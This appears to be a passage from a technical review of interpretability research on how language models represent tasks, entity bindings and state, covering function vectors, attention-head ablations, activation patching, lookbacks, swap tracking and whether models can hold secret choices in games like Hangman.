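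However, the vector sometimes selects only part of the task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), discussed in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, used prompts that combine two tasks, such as "France, big → Paris, small". A task vector from these prompts led the model to produce the capital but not the antonym that should follow it. The vector apparently held only what the model needed for the next word.

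### Heads that bring up the labels and heads that choose between them

A function vector could raise accuracy on film reviews by making the labels "positive" and "negative" more likely than all other words in the vocabulary, or by favouring the correct label over the other. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Haolin Yang, Hakaze Cho and Naoya Inoue identify the first effect with task recognition and the second with task learning. They looked for attention heads responsible for each in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations per prompt.

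Their scores are based on the model's final step, which computes each word's logit as the dot product of the residual stream and that word's vector **u** in the output matrix. The vectors for "positive" and "negative" define a plane in the space of possible activations, and the vectors for more labels define a space with more dimensions. Yang and colleagues call this space the *task subspace*.

A head's recognition score is the length of the part of its output **a** that lies in this subspace, with P standing for projection onto the subspace:

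recognition score = ‖P**a**‖

The learning score measures how well that part points towards the right label and away from the wrong ones:

learning score = average over wrong labels of **a** · (**u**_right − **u**_wrong) ÷ ‖P**a**‖

Suppose activations had three dimensions, with "positive" along the first, "negative" along the second and everything unrelated along the third. Suppose also that the right answer is "positive". A head that adds (2, 2, 0.5) has a recognition score of 2.8 and a learning score of 0, because it raises both labels equally. A head that adds (0.6, −0.2, 3) has a recognition score of only 0.6. Its learning score is 1.3, close to the maximum of 1.4, because the small part of its output that lies in the plane of the two labels strongly favours "positive".

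In the geometrical picture, recognition heads move the activation at the last position towards the task subspace, where the labels become likely answers, and learning heads rotate it within the subspace towards the right label. To test this, Yang and colleagues added the summed outputs of the top 3% of each kind of head to an activation from an earlier layer. The recognition heads' outputs brought the activation closer to the subspace. The learning heads' outputs did not, but they widened the gap between the logits of right and wrong labels.

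The two scores are in effect the length and the direction of the same projected vector, so they could pick out different heads even if the heads did not have separate functions. Simpler scores based on raw logits gave very similar lists of recognition and learning heads. The separation therefore depends partly on the scoring method, which makes the ablations important.

The researchers measured accuracy and how often the model's answer was one of the labels, whether or not it was correct. In Llama3-8B, removing the top 3% of recognition heads (about 30 of 1,024) cut the share of answers that were labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Accuracy also fell sharply, since an answer that isn't a label can't be correct. Removing the same number of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of label answers by only about 10%. The model still usually answered "positive" or "negative"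 but chose the wrong one more often.

Learning heads attend mainly to the text the model has to classify, while recognition heads attend more to the labels in the demonstrations. Two further tests suggest that learning heads still learn from the prompt, rather than just classifying the text using knowledge from training. When the researchers scrambled the letters in the demonstration texts but left the test review intact, removing the learning heads hardly mattered, so their usual contribution depends on readable demonstrations. When they replaced the labels with numbers, removing the learning heads did about as much harm as before, although numbers have little to do with sentiment or with whether one sentence follows from another.

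Removing the recognition heads identified with ordinary labels had little effect when the labels were numbers. Yet in the Llama models, the recognition heads identified on film reviews were also essential on a dataset whose labels were "true" and "false". These heads seem to handle several sets of familiar words but not numbers, which is narrower than a general ability to recognise tasks.

Recognition heads are also in deeper layers than learning heads, which seems to be the reverse of the expected order. Yang and colleagues explain that the right label ranks above the wrong ones after only a few layers, while the labels as a group rank above unrelated words only much later. "Recognition" here is therefore a late step in producing an answer of the right kind, and its timing does not show when the model first identifies the task.

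#### Induction heads and task vectors

Induction heads mostly serve recognition. The top 10% of induction heads ranked, on average, around the top 20% of recognition heads but only around the top 50% of learning heads, and removing them had much the same effect as removing recognition heads. This fits the layout of the prompts, where every label follows a colon and so does the answer. A head that attends to what came after earlier colons therefore finds all the labels and copies a mixture of them. Yang and colleagues also defined induction heads by how strongly they attend to the labels, which makes some overlap with recognition likely.

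The same heads help explain why function vectors work so well on classification. When models were given no demonstrations, vectors built from recognition heads raised accuracy close to the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads helped less. The models had mostly lacked a cue to answer with one of the labels. The Qwen models were an exception, since both kinds of vector worked about equally well on them, and they already did better than the other models without demonstrations.

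The result changed when the task was to write a short film review with a given sentiment. There is no fixed list of possible reviews, so bringing up the right labels is not enough. A language model judge gave higher ratings to reviews steered with vectors from learning heads, although in Yi-34B steering made the reviews worse than no steering. How far a vector can replace demonstrations therefore depends on whether the difficult part of the task is finding the set of answers or choosing the right one.

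### Task schema and binding

*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) makes a similar division but claims more strongly that the two parts are separate. Its main prompts pair names with sports. The *task schema* is the type of task, here giving a sport for a name. *Binding* is the association between particular items, such as Tim and basketball. Binding differs from task learning in the sentiment experiments because the name Tim doesn't suggest basketball and there is no general rule to learn. The model has to hold the pair as internal state and retrieve it.

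To transfer the schema, Kim recorded the output of late feed-forward blocks while the model read a prompt that paired names with foods, then inserted that output while the model read a prompt that paired names with sports. The probability of food words rose in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim ran OPT-1.3B on a prompt in which Tim goes with basketball, recorded the entire residual stream at the last position after layer 22 of 24, and substituted it into a prompt in which Tim goes with tennis. The model answered "basketball" in 62% of trials.

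There is reasonable evidence that the late feed-forward blocks carry information about the type of task. In eight transformers, inserting activations from another prompt of the same type preserved on average 113.8% of the demonstrations' effect, while inserting activations from a prompt of a different type preserved 0.9%. A figure above 100% means the inserted activations had more effect than the demonstrations. In Llama-2-7B, adding such an activation vector to a prompt with no demonstrations raised the probability of the correct animal sound from 0.3% to 68.5%, compared with only 2.4% for a random vector of the same size.

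The evidence on binding is weaker. In Kim's 24 tests of one small model, prompts failed to establish a binding 11 times. Most of these failures occurred because the model copied the answer from another demonstration, and none because it fell back on the answer it would have given without the prompt. This would be an important result if it held in larger tests and other models. Kim also reports success rates of 83.3% and 41.7%, but the results on prior knowledge and the discussion of applications contradict each other about which rate applies to answers the model already considered likely and which to unlikely ones. It is therefore unclear from these rates whether prior knowledge helps or hinders.

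### Is this a double dissociation?

Kim calls the results a double dissociation, a term from neuropsychology. If one brain injury impairs speech but not comprehension, that is a single dissociation, and speech might be the more fragile of two abilities that depend on the same system. If another injury impairs comprehension but not speech, the dissociation is double, and that explanation no longer works.

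The equivalent for a language model would be two interventions, one that changes only the type of task and one that changes only the binding. That takes four measurements, but Kim's comparison has two.

| What Kim replaced | Shift to the other prompt's type of answer | The other prompt's exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Output of late feed-forward blocks | 100% of trials | No result |
| Whole residual stream after layer 22 | No result | 62% of trials |

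The missing results matter because the two interventions overlap. The residual stream after layer 22 includes most of what the late feed-forward blocks have added, so replacing it would almost certainly transfer the type of task too. Kim's binding test could not detect this because both prompts were about sports. The schema test, in turn, may not have separated the type of task from the specific answer. If the food prompt paired Tim with pizza, the late feed-forward output may have carried "pizza" itself, and the resulting increase in the probability of "pizza" would still count as a shift towards food.

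The schema test's 100% and the binding test's 62% are not comparable. The schema test counts any shift in probability towards a list of about 50 food words, however small, while the binding test requires one particular word to become the model's top answer. Binding might also have scored close to 100% by the schema standard. With at most two layers left to run, replacing the whole residual stream is close to replacing the answer. The failures may be partly due to the last layers' attention heads attending to the original prompt again, rather than to fragile storage.

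Yang and colleagues come closer to a double dissociation because they ablated both sets of heads in the same way and recorded the same measures each time. Removing learning heads mostly spared recognition. Removing recognition heads was bound to reduce accuracy, because their measure counts an answer as correct only if it is a label. A fairer measure compares only the logits of the labels. When they applied this measure at each layer, they found that the gap between right and wrong labels collapsed without the top learning heads. Removing the top recognition heads, by contrast, kept the activations from approaching the task subspace. This is good evidence that the effects are separable, at least for classification with familiar labels.

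### What causes the answer and what stays the same

If a function vector represents a relation itself, such as "hot" being the opposite of "cold", it should look much the same whether the prompt is a list of word pairs, a multiple-choice question or in French. Opiełka and colleagues tested this with seven relations, including antonyms, causes and effects, and past tenses. They gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters each relation as English word pairs, as word pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions.

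Function vectors for the same relation in different formats were nearly orthogonal. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format instead of by relation.

The researchers then searched for heads that do represent the relation consistently. For each head, they computed how similar its outputs were for every pair of prompts, and correlated these similarities with labels of 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for pairs that don't. They summed the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations and called the result a *concept vector*.

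The two methods ranked mostly different heads highest. The top five heads for causal effect and the top five for consistency did not overlap in any model, and the top 20 lists shared between zero and four heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the top 100 lists shared 28 heads, while two random lists of that length would share about ten.

Opiełka and colleagues tested what the difference means in practice by steering the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave it a prompt with three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then the word "salty". Before steering, the model assigned a probability of 49% to the first token of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table lists the largest change in probability after adding each antonym vector.

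| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French pairs | Start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts steered the model towards the answer format of those prompts. So a function vector selects something more specific than a relation, closer to "give the antonym in this format". Concept vectors had a steadier effect, but they did almost nothing in prompts without demonstrations, so they could only strengthen a relation already present in the prompt.

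The consistent heads may still help produce the answer, because step 2 of the extraction method restores one head at a time and can miss heads that have an effect only together. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the consistent heads might detect the relation while the causal heads carry it out, or that the consistent heads might be a backup that the model rarely needs. Their experiments do not show which explanation, if either, is correct.

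### Heads that oppose the answer

A function vector is a sum, so it may not show when its parts oppose each other. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three small Pythia models pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule. In "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3," the rule might be that pairs adding up to more than seven are labelled A, which makes A the answer. Among the heads whose contribution depended on the labels, Wang distinguished *writers*, which support the right answer, from *cancellers*, which work against it.

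Removing the cancellers improved accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one combination, removing the writers lowered the right label's log-probability advantage over the wrong one by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both barely changed it. A researcher who had tested only removing both groups together might have concluded that these heads were irrelevant to the task.

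A head's role also depends on the task. One group of heads that acted as cancellers in the number task supported correct answers on antonyms, where removing the group lowered the right word's logit by 1.56.

These models were only 55 to 61% accurate on the number tasks, where guessing gives about 50%, so cancellers may matter less in a model that has mastered its task. The results also depend on the measure. Replacing the writers with their average output always reduced the right label's average advantage, but it raised accuracy on one type of rule. The paper's title is also broader than its evidence. Han-yu Wang selected candidate heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, whose procedure keeps the heads that most increase the probability of the right answer and so would tend to leave out cancellers.

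### How examples combine

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* examines how several demonstrations produce one function vector. Entang Wang and colleagues blocked attention so that the last position could read only one demonstration and the final question, and extracted a vector **v**ᵢ for each demonstration in turn. They then tried to rebuild the vector for the full prompt as a weighted sum:

**v** ≈ w₁**v**₁ + w₂**v**₂ + … + wₙ**v**ₙ

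The weights depended on a demonstration's position but were the same for every prompt in a batch. In the Gemma model used for the main experiments, the average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and actual vectors was at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Inserting the rebuilt vector produced most of the effect of inserting the actual one.

Some of this follows from the architecture, because an attention head always outputs a weighted average. But the architecture does not guarantee that one set of weights fits many prompts, or that a demonstration contributes much the same thing alone as it does alongside other demonstrations.

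The demonstrations also affect one another's weights in this addition. In a past-tense task, for example, "put → put" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word", while "walk → walked" is not. In prompts where three of ten demonstrations were unambiguous, those three received 61% of the attention that went to demonstrations in the intact model, and 32% when the researchers prevented the demonstrations from attending to each other. Changing only where the heads attended usually improved the function vector more than changing the content they read there.

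This fits the Bayesian account fairly well, since evidence there also adds up (as log odds) and an ambiguous demonstration contributes little. But an attention head averages instead of summing, so its output does not automatically grow as evidence accumulates. Entang Wang and colleagues also point out that in many theoretical models of in-context learning, attention favours demonstrations that resemble the final question, whereas the heads they studied favoured demonstrations that make the task clear. Their experiments cover simple mappings between words, and it is unknown whether the instructions and examples of a long, many-step task combine the same way.

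### Instructions as geometric maps

An instruction can also select a task without any demonstrations. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or images under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". They then looked for a single mathematical map that turns each input's activation under the first instruction into its activation under the second.

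| Map | Formula | What it does to the set of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | **x** + **b** | Shifts them all by the same vector |
| Rotation or reflection with uniform scaling | **b** + c(**x** − **a**)Q | Also turns and resizes the whole set |
| Scaling along separate axes | **b** + (**x** − **a**)QD | Also stretches some directions more than others |
| Affine map | **b** + (**x** − **a**)M | Also mixes directions |
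| Nonlinear map | **b** + g(**x** − **a**) | Also bends the set |

Translation accounted for the largest share of the change. This helps explain why function vectors work, since adding a function vector is a translation. But translations and rotations don't change the distances between texts. When the question is about emotion, sad stories about different topics should move closer together, which requires stretching or mixing directions.

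Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the maps by replacing a model's activation for a new text with the mapped one and letting the model continue. Translation alone moved the answers a good way towards the second instruction. The affine map was the first to come close to reproducing the new arrangement of the texts, and it moved the answers closer still. The nonlinear map added less. These maps are only relatively simple. In Llama3-8B, a translation has 4,096 adjustable numbers and the matrix M in an affine map has nearly 17 million. A map that fits well describes how two sets of activations differ, but not how the model produces either set from an instruction.

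In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that different ways of prompting a model achieved similar performance through different internal representations. They measured *manifold capacity*, which indicates how easily a linear classifier could separate a task's categories using the model's activations. A function vector extracted from demonstrations may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model represents a written instruction.

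### What patching can show about separate mechanisms

Patching can show that an activation is enough to change which task a model performs. Function vectors are the best evidence from inside large models that a prompt can select a task. Ablation can also show that a model depends on certain components, as Yang and colleagues found for recognition heads. When two interventions affect different aspects of a model's behaviour, those aspects can vary separately.

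Two separable effects may still come from one mechanism. The same attention head can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another, so heads don't map one-to-one to functions. Different heads may also hold the same information, as the causal and consistent heads do for antonyms. An intervention can seem to do nothing because two opposing effects cancelled out or because other components compensated.

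A cleaner test of schema and binding would use a prompt that gives each person both a sport and a food, such as "Tim: tennis, pizza; Ann: golf, soup", and then asks for Tim's sport. A researcher would then patch in activations from a run that asks for Ann's food. If the answer changed from "tennis" to "pizza", the patch would have transferred the type of question but not the person. "Golf" would mean it had transferred the person but not the type of question, and "soup" would mean both. All the outcomes are single words, so the same measure of success applies to each. Finding one set of activations that reliably produced "pizza" and another that reliably produced "golf" would be a double dissociation.

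## Interventions on what a model holds about the current text

A function vector can specify that the answer should be an antonym, but it doesn't contain the words of a new prompt, which the model has to track separately. To answer the prompt "Ann loves ale. Joe loves jam. Pete loves pie. Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", the model has to bind Tim to tea, as Kim's models had to bind names to sports. Researchers study this *entity binding* by moving activations between stories with different pairings.

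### Three ways to find Tim's tea

At the end of the question, the model has to retrieve "tea" from earlier in the text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways it could do this. The model could work out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieve the item in that position. It could use the name "Tim" to find the item associated with it. Or it could use an internal pointer, an activation that refers directly to the word "tea".

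The internal pointer is useful for a question like "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches backwards, so the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later. The model therefore has to use "tea" to get a pointer to "Tim" and then follow the pointer, because it can't search for a name marked with "tea".

On an ordinary prompt, all three methods give the same answer. To tell them apart, the researchers used a second prompt: "Joe loves ale. Ann loves pie. Pete loves jam. Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the residual stream at the last position of this prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, into the run on the original prompt. The answer then depends on what the copied activation contains.

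| Content of the copied activation | What it picks out in the original story | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The position of Ann's pair, which is second | The second pair, Joe's | "jam" |
| The name "Ann" | Ann's pair | "ale" |
| A pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | "pie" |
| None of these | Tim's pair, as before | "tea" |

All three effects occurred. In Gemma-2-2b, with 20 groups of three items each, the copied position almost entirely determined the answer when it was at the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. Position therefore gives only a rough location in the middle of a list, while the associated word and the internal pointer each identify one group precisely. The pointer mattered most when the requested item came first in its group, and the associated word mattered most when the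 item came last, as expected if attention only reaches backwards. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They summarised it in a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, by the associated word and by the internal pointer. N is a bell curve centred on p that is wider for positions in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that put all the probability on the group at position p scored 0.44.

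That comparison makes position look less useful than it is. Spreading the probability evenly over all the groups scored 0.50, so the 0.44 mainly reflects a penalty for false precision. When the researchers kept the bell curve and left out the other two terms, the formula scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Position still isn't enough by itself, but it contributes a good deal to the formula's score. The researchers also designed the prompts to make the three signals conflict, so the experiment shows which signals the model can use, but not which it relies on when they agree.

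### A pointer without a target

The answer "pie" in this test could mean either that the copied activation contains a pointer to "pie", or that the model had already fetched the word and the patch copied the answer itself.

To test whether the activation contained the word itself or a pointer to it, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the original story. The patched model should answer "cod" if the activation contained the word. A pointer would have no target in the original story, so the model could not follow it.

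Patching the layer just before retrieval did not make the model answer "cod", but patching the next layer did. The second result shows that the model will name an item that is absent from the text, so the activation at the earlier layer must refer to an item without containing it. This is not pointer use, because the target is in the prompt rather than in the weights.

Long texts weaken these signals. In a task about the contents of boxes, the associated word had less influence on Gemma-2-2b as more filler sentences separated the groups. With 10,000 tokens of filler, information about position had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This might help explain why models tend to overlook material in the middle of long documents, though the test covered only one small model and one task.

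### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces internal pointers through a longer series of steps. Each story in the study has two characters who fill containers with drinks. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what each character believes the cup contains, the model should answer "coffee" for Carla and "unknown" for Bob, because he didn't see her fill it.

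Their account of how the model answers the question about Carla is as follows:

1. While processing the story, the model marks each character, container and drink with an *ordering ID*, an activation pattern that indicates whether it is the first or second of its kind.
2. At the position of each drink, the model stores copies of the ordering IDs of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their ordering IDs to the last position. Attention matches these with the copies stored at "coffee" and fetches the drink's ordering ID, which is "second".
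4. The model uses that ID as a pointer to find "coffee" again and fetches the word.

Steps 3 and 4 are *lookbacks*. In each, the model has already placed one copy of a reference with information that may be needed later and another where that information is needed, and attention connects the two. This arrangement suits a model that processes a story before any question about it, because the model only has to label information for later retrieval, not prepare an answer to every possible question. Tang and colleagues found no running record of all the boxes when they probed CodeLlama, which is consistent with this account.

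To test step 4, the researchers used a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are different, so that the right answer is "tea". They copied the residual stream at the last position from this run into the original run. If the activation contained the answer, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the pointer "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink in the original story and output "beer".

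In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, patching any layer from 34 to 52 produced the answer "beer", and patching layers after 56 produced "tea". "Beer" is the wrong answer to both prompts, so it can't have been copied from either prompt's answer. The model apparently follows the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

The researchers also added a sentence stating whether Bob can observe Carla's actions. They took activations from a story where he can, patched them into a story where he can't, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Patching only the added sentence worked at layers 10 to 23, and patching only the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places together did. A lookback would explain the gap, because once the model has made two copies of a reference, changing only one makes them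 mismatch. Prakash and colleagues think this lookback identifies the character who was observed, but what it fetches remains less clear because the stories have only two characters.

The experiments used only stories that the model had answered correctly, so they don't explain its errors. An ordering ID is also a kind of position, and with only two characters, that position is always the beginning or end of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest that the model would also need other signals in longer stories.

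### Processing the request and fetching the item

A model can start a lookback only after it has worked out what information the question requires. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2025) examined how widely models separate this step from retrieving the answer. They assembled ORION, 15 datasets from six areas, including question answering, translation and computer code. Within each dataset, any request can be paired with any text.

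Suppose one prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and another asks for the name of the main character in a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the run on the Valencia story to the run on the Paris story. In Pythia-2.8b, which has 32 layers, the answer depended on where they patched:

| Patched layer | Answer | What the patch transferred |
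|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | "Bob" | Nothing that affected the answer |
| 15 or 16 | "Paris" | The request for a city |
| After 27 | "Valencia" | The finished answer |

In the middle layers, the last position contains a request that later layers can apply to a different story. Variengien and Winsor call this effect *request-patching*. It worked in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, in models ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They counted a success when the combined answer, such as "Paris", got at least 70% of the probability the model normally gives the right answer. It worked even when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the activation represents the meaning of the request, not just its layout.

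The "Valencia" result also supports the suspicion that Kim's late patch transferred an answer and not a binding.

Request-patching did not work for large models on one of the simplest tasks, which was to continue a repeated pattern. Pythia-2.8b as a whole follows a general scheme, with a clean division between layers, but some of the components inside those layers apply only to certain words. For example, the researchers found attention heads that helped retrieve the city only if it was a particular one, such as Cusco.

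### Keeping track of swaps

Recalling that Tim loves tea is relatively easy because the story never changes what he loves. A model has to do more work when the text describes things that move. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to give the order of three or five objects after each in a series of rearrangements. The five-object version is a useful test case because one can translate many other problems into it, including evaluating logical expressions and simulating any machine with a finite number of states.

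The models learned one of two shortcuts instead of updating the order after every step. If each update takes one layer, a hundred steps need a hundred layers, and most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12.

In the *associative* mechanism, the model combines neighbouring steps before applying them to the objects. Suppose three cups start in the order ABC, and the steps are to swap the first two cups, swap the last two, swap the first two again and swap the last two again. The first pair of swaps amounts to moving the first cup to the end, and so does the second pair. Doing that twice gives CAB. Each layer doubles the number of steps that the model has combined:

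(a₁a₂)(a₃a₄) = a₁a₂a₃a₄

A hundred steps therefore need only about seven layers, since 2⁷ = 128.

In the *parity-associative* mechanism, the model first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even. With three cups, the possible orders are ABC, BCA and CAB after an even number of swaps, and ACB, BAC and CBA after an odd number. The model then combines neighbouring steps to find which of the three remaining orders is correct.

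Li, Guo and Andreas used patching tests, among other evidence, to tell the mechanisms apart. They changed the first step of a sequence, ran the model, and restored the original activations for the opening positions at one layer. In both kinds of model, the number of positions they had to restore to recover the original answer grew exponentially with layer depth, because information about the first step had already moved to later positions. In parity-associative models, however, patching across a range of layers recovered part of the answer but left the odd-or-even part wrong.

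The probing and attention results were consistent with the patching results. Probes could decode the parity of the swaps (whether their number was odd or even) from the early layers of parity-associative models, but only from the last layer of associative models, if at all. Only parity-associative models had attention heads that picked out the steps equivalent to an odd number of swaps.

Both mechanisms worked almost perfectly up to about the 100-step length of the training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. Associative models usually remained accurate for longer sequences. Beyond a certain length, parity-associative models no longer gave the right order but still got the parity (odd or even) right. In associative models, both kinds of accuracy failed at the same length.

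The order of the training data alone could determine which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they had been through ordinary pretraining and the parity-associative one if they had not. Training a model first to say whether the number of swaps was odd or even led it to the parity-associative mechanism, while first training a new model to predict artificial text with recurring topics led it to the associative one.

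This evidence counts against step-by-step updating, which would have produced a different pattern in the patching and probing results, but it doesn't prove that a model carries out exactly the algorithm described. These models also received extensive training on the task, and Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for events in an ordinary story, such as a key moving between boxes.

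### The same examples in activations and weights

All the information in these experiments is in activations. To test how much that matters, Niu and colleagues gave a model the same examples in the prompt, through brief training that changed its weights, or both. The examples used invented words, so the model could not already know the answers. Some stated facts for the model to recall, and others taught a rule for *conditional arithmetic*, in which the model compares two numbers and then adds or subtracts them depending on the result.

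The table gives the accuracy for 50 examples, with 20 training steps where the weights changed.

| Model | Recall: activations | Recall: weights | Recall: both | Conditional arithmetic: activations | Conditional arithmetic: weights | Conditional arithmetic: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 2.0% | 92.0% | 25.7% | 39.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 5.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 32.3% | 99.3% |
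| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 2.0% | 84.7% | 60.3% | 3.0% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 3.7% | 19.3% | 81.0% | 45.7% | 93.7% |

With only two training steps, recall from the weights was below 1% in every model, and conditional arithmetic was again most accurate with both. Even after 200 steps, Qwen3-1.7B recalled only 4.7% of the facts from its weights. These results concern brief training on a few examples, since pretraining clearly does store facts in weights. Changing the weights could also interfere with recall from the prompt, which fell from 100% to 19.3% in Llama.

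Activations were better than weights for recalling facts, as many researchers had expected, but weights were not consistently better for learning tasks, as they had also expected. On a task that required only addition or subtraction, Qwen3-1.7B scored 94.7% using its weights after two training steps and 77.0% using its activations. Qwen3-8B scored 8.3% using its weights and 86.3% using its activations.

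Using both activations and weights remained better on conditional arithmetic as the number of examples grew. With 2,000 examples, Qwen3-1.7B scored 83% using both, 37% using activations alone and 12% using weights alone. Niu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of memory support different parts of the task. Neurons associated with comparing the numbers were more active when the examples were in the prompt, and neurons associated with the arithmetic were more active when training had changed the weights. This pattern fits the scores, but the researchers did not switch off either set of neurons to test whether the corresponding part of the task failed. A model that uses both also processes the examples repeatedly, which might help even if the two kinds of memory do not support different parts of the task.

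### Choices that a model has not written down

Ordinary memory tests put the information to be remembered in the text. In one test from *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), the model reads where several people live and that some of them move, then has to name their current cities. It is harder to tell what a model holds when a user asks it to think of a number between 1 and 10 and keep it secret. The model will usually agree, but its agreement doesn't show whether it has chosen a number.

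Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that a model asked to pick a secret number need not have picked one when it replies "DONE". If many copies of the same model receive the request and all give that reply, the weights and the text are the same in every run, so the activations are too. Random sampling can make runs differ only by producing different tokens, and these runs have all produced the same ones. One run therefore can't contain a secret 3 while another contains a secret 7. The key-value cache can't hold a different number in each run either, because the model computes everything in it from those same tokens.

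Shkolnikov asked Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B to secretly choose one of ten options. When the models later had to reveal their choice, their answers were spread across all ten, so the request had not created a choice. The models could keep a choice that was stated in the prompt. They gave that option about 99.9% of the probability, and in a separate test they recovered its value in all 160 cases.

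This argument doesn't rule out a choice that is the same in every run. If a model always picked 7, the weights and the request would determine that choice, and a probe might find it in the activations. But then the later answers should not have been spread across ten options.

Earlier tests in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) found related failures. In a guessing game, models were asked about a hidden number in separate questions, and they did not concentrate their probability on any single number. In a second game, they had to think of an object and compare it with others, and they eventually contradicted themselves, for instance by describing it as both larger than a car and smaller than a soccer ball. The title overstates the result, because models do hold some information without writing it down, such as ordering IDs and combined swaps. These tests show that models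 fail to hold a choice that the text leaves open.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turned the problem into a theorem. Suppose the visible letters are "_ a _ e", and both "cake" and "game" are still possible. If the player guesses K, the right reply is yes for "cake" and no for "game". A model that has only the public conversation draws its reply from

π(reply | conversation so far, new guess)

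and these probabilities are the same whichever word is supposed to be the secret. They can't be right for both. As with the numbers, a model that always used the same word would escape the problem, so the theorem rules out a free choice of secret and not every possible secret.

To test this, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game after four turns and split it into branches. In one, the model had to reveal its word. In each of the others, it had to say whether a particular candidate was the secret word. The candidates included the revealed word and other words that fitted the clues. Four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters confirmed the revealed word and no other candidate in 2 to 12% of games.

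*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) describes a number-guessing game in which the host has no secret number but never contradicts itself. For each guess, the host randomly picks a number that fits all its previous answers and replies as if that were the secret. In simulations, the player needed 5.92 guesses on average, the same as against a host with a real secret. A consistent game therefore doesn't prove that the model chose a number at the start.

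Playing this way is hard for a language model because every reply has to fit all the earlier ones. In another simulation, a host that took the earlier answers into account 95% of the time still contradicted itself in 12% of games. Kocakir and Ugurdag also played five games with ChatGPT Voice on November 26, 2026. In every game, it said it had chosen a number but later contradicted its earlier answers, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten. Five games in one language are a small sample, but they show that the problem still occurs in a current product.

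### Writing the state down

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and users often don't see it. If a model writes "my number is 7" in its reasoning, it can use that number later as long as the text is still available. Reasoning text can therefore preserve a random choice that activations alone could not. It also helps with long calculations, because a model has a fixed number of layers to produce each token, but a written result goes back in at the first layer. To track a hundred swaps, a model could write the new order after each one, so that it only has to work out one swap at a time.

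In a test from *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, a model had to think of four numbers, duplicate the series, and then move and discard numbers until two remained. The steps guarantee that those two are equal. When models had to answer directly, most succeeded less than 6% of the time, and the best, LLaMA-3.1-405B, reached 26%. Instructions to reason step by step raised DeepSeek-V3 from 2.7% to 32%. Among models trained to write long reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and o3-mini 96.7%, but o4-mini scored only 36%.

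Written reasoning clearly helped, but a high score doesn't prove that a model kept four numbers in mind from the start. The conversation followed a script in which the model only acknowledged each instruction, so it could choose the numbers after the last question and then work through the steps. It could also recognise the trick and name any number twice.

The Hangman experiment is a better test of whether reasoning text preserves a choice between turns. The four models were consistent in 2 to 12% of games when Baldelli and colleagues deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and in 82 to 98% when they kept it. The weights and the rules of the game were the same, so the difference came from whether the earlier reasoning remained in the text.

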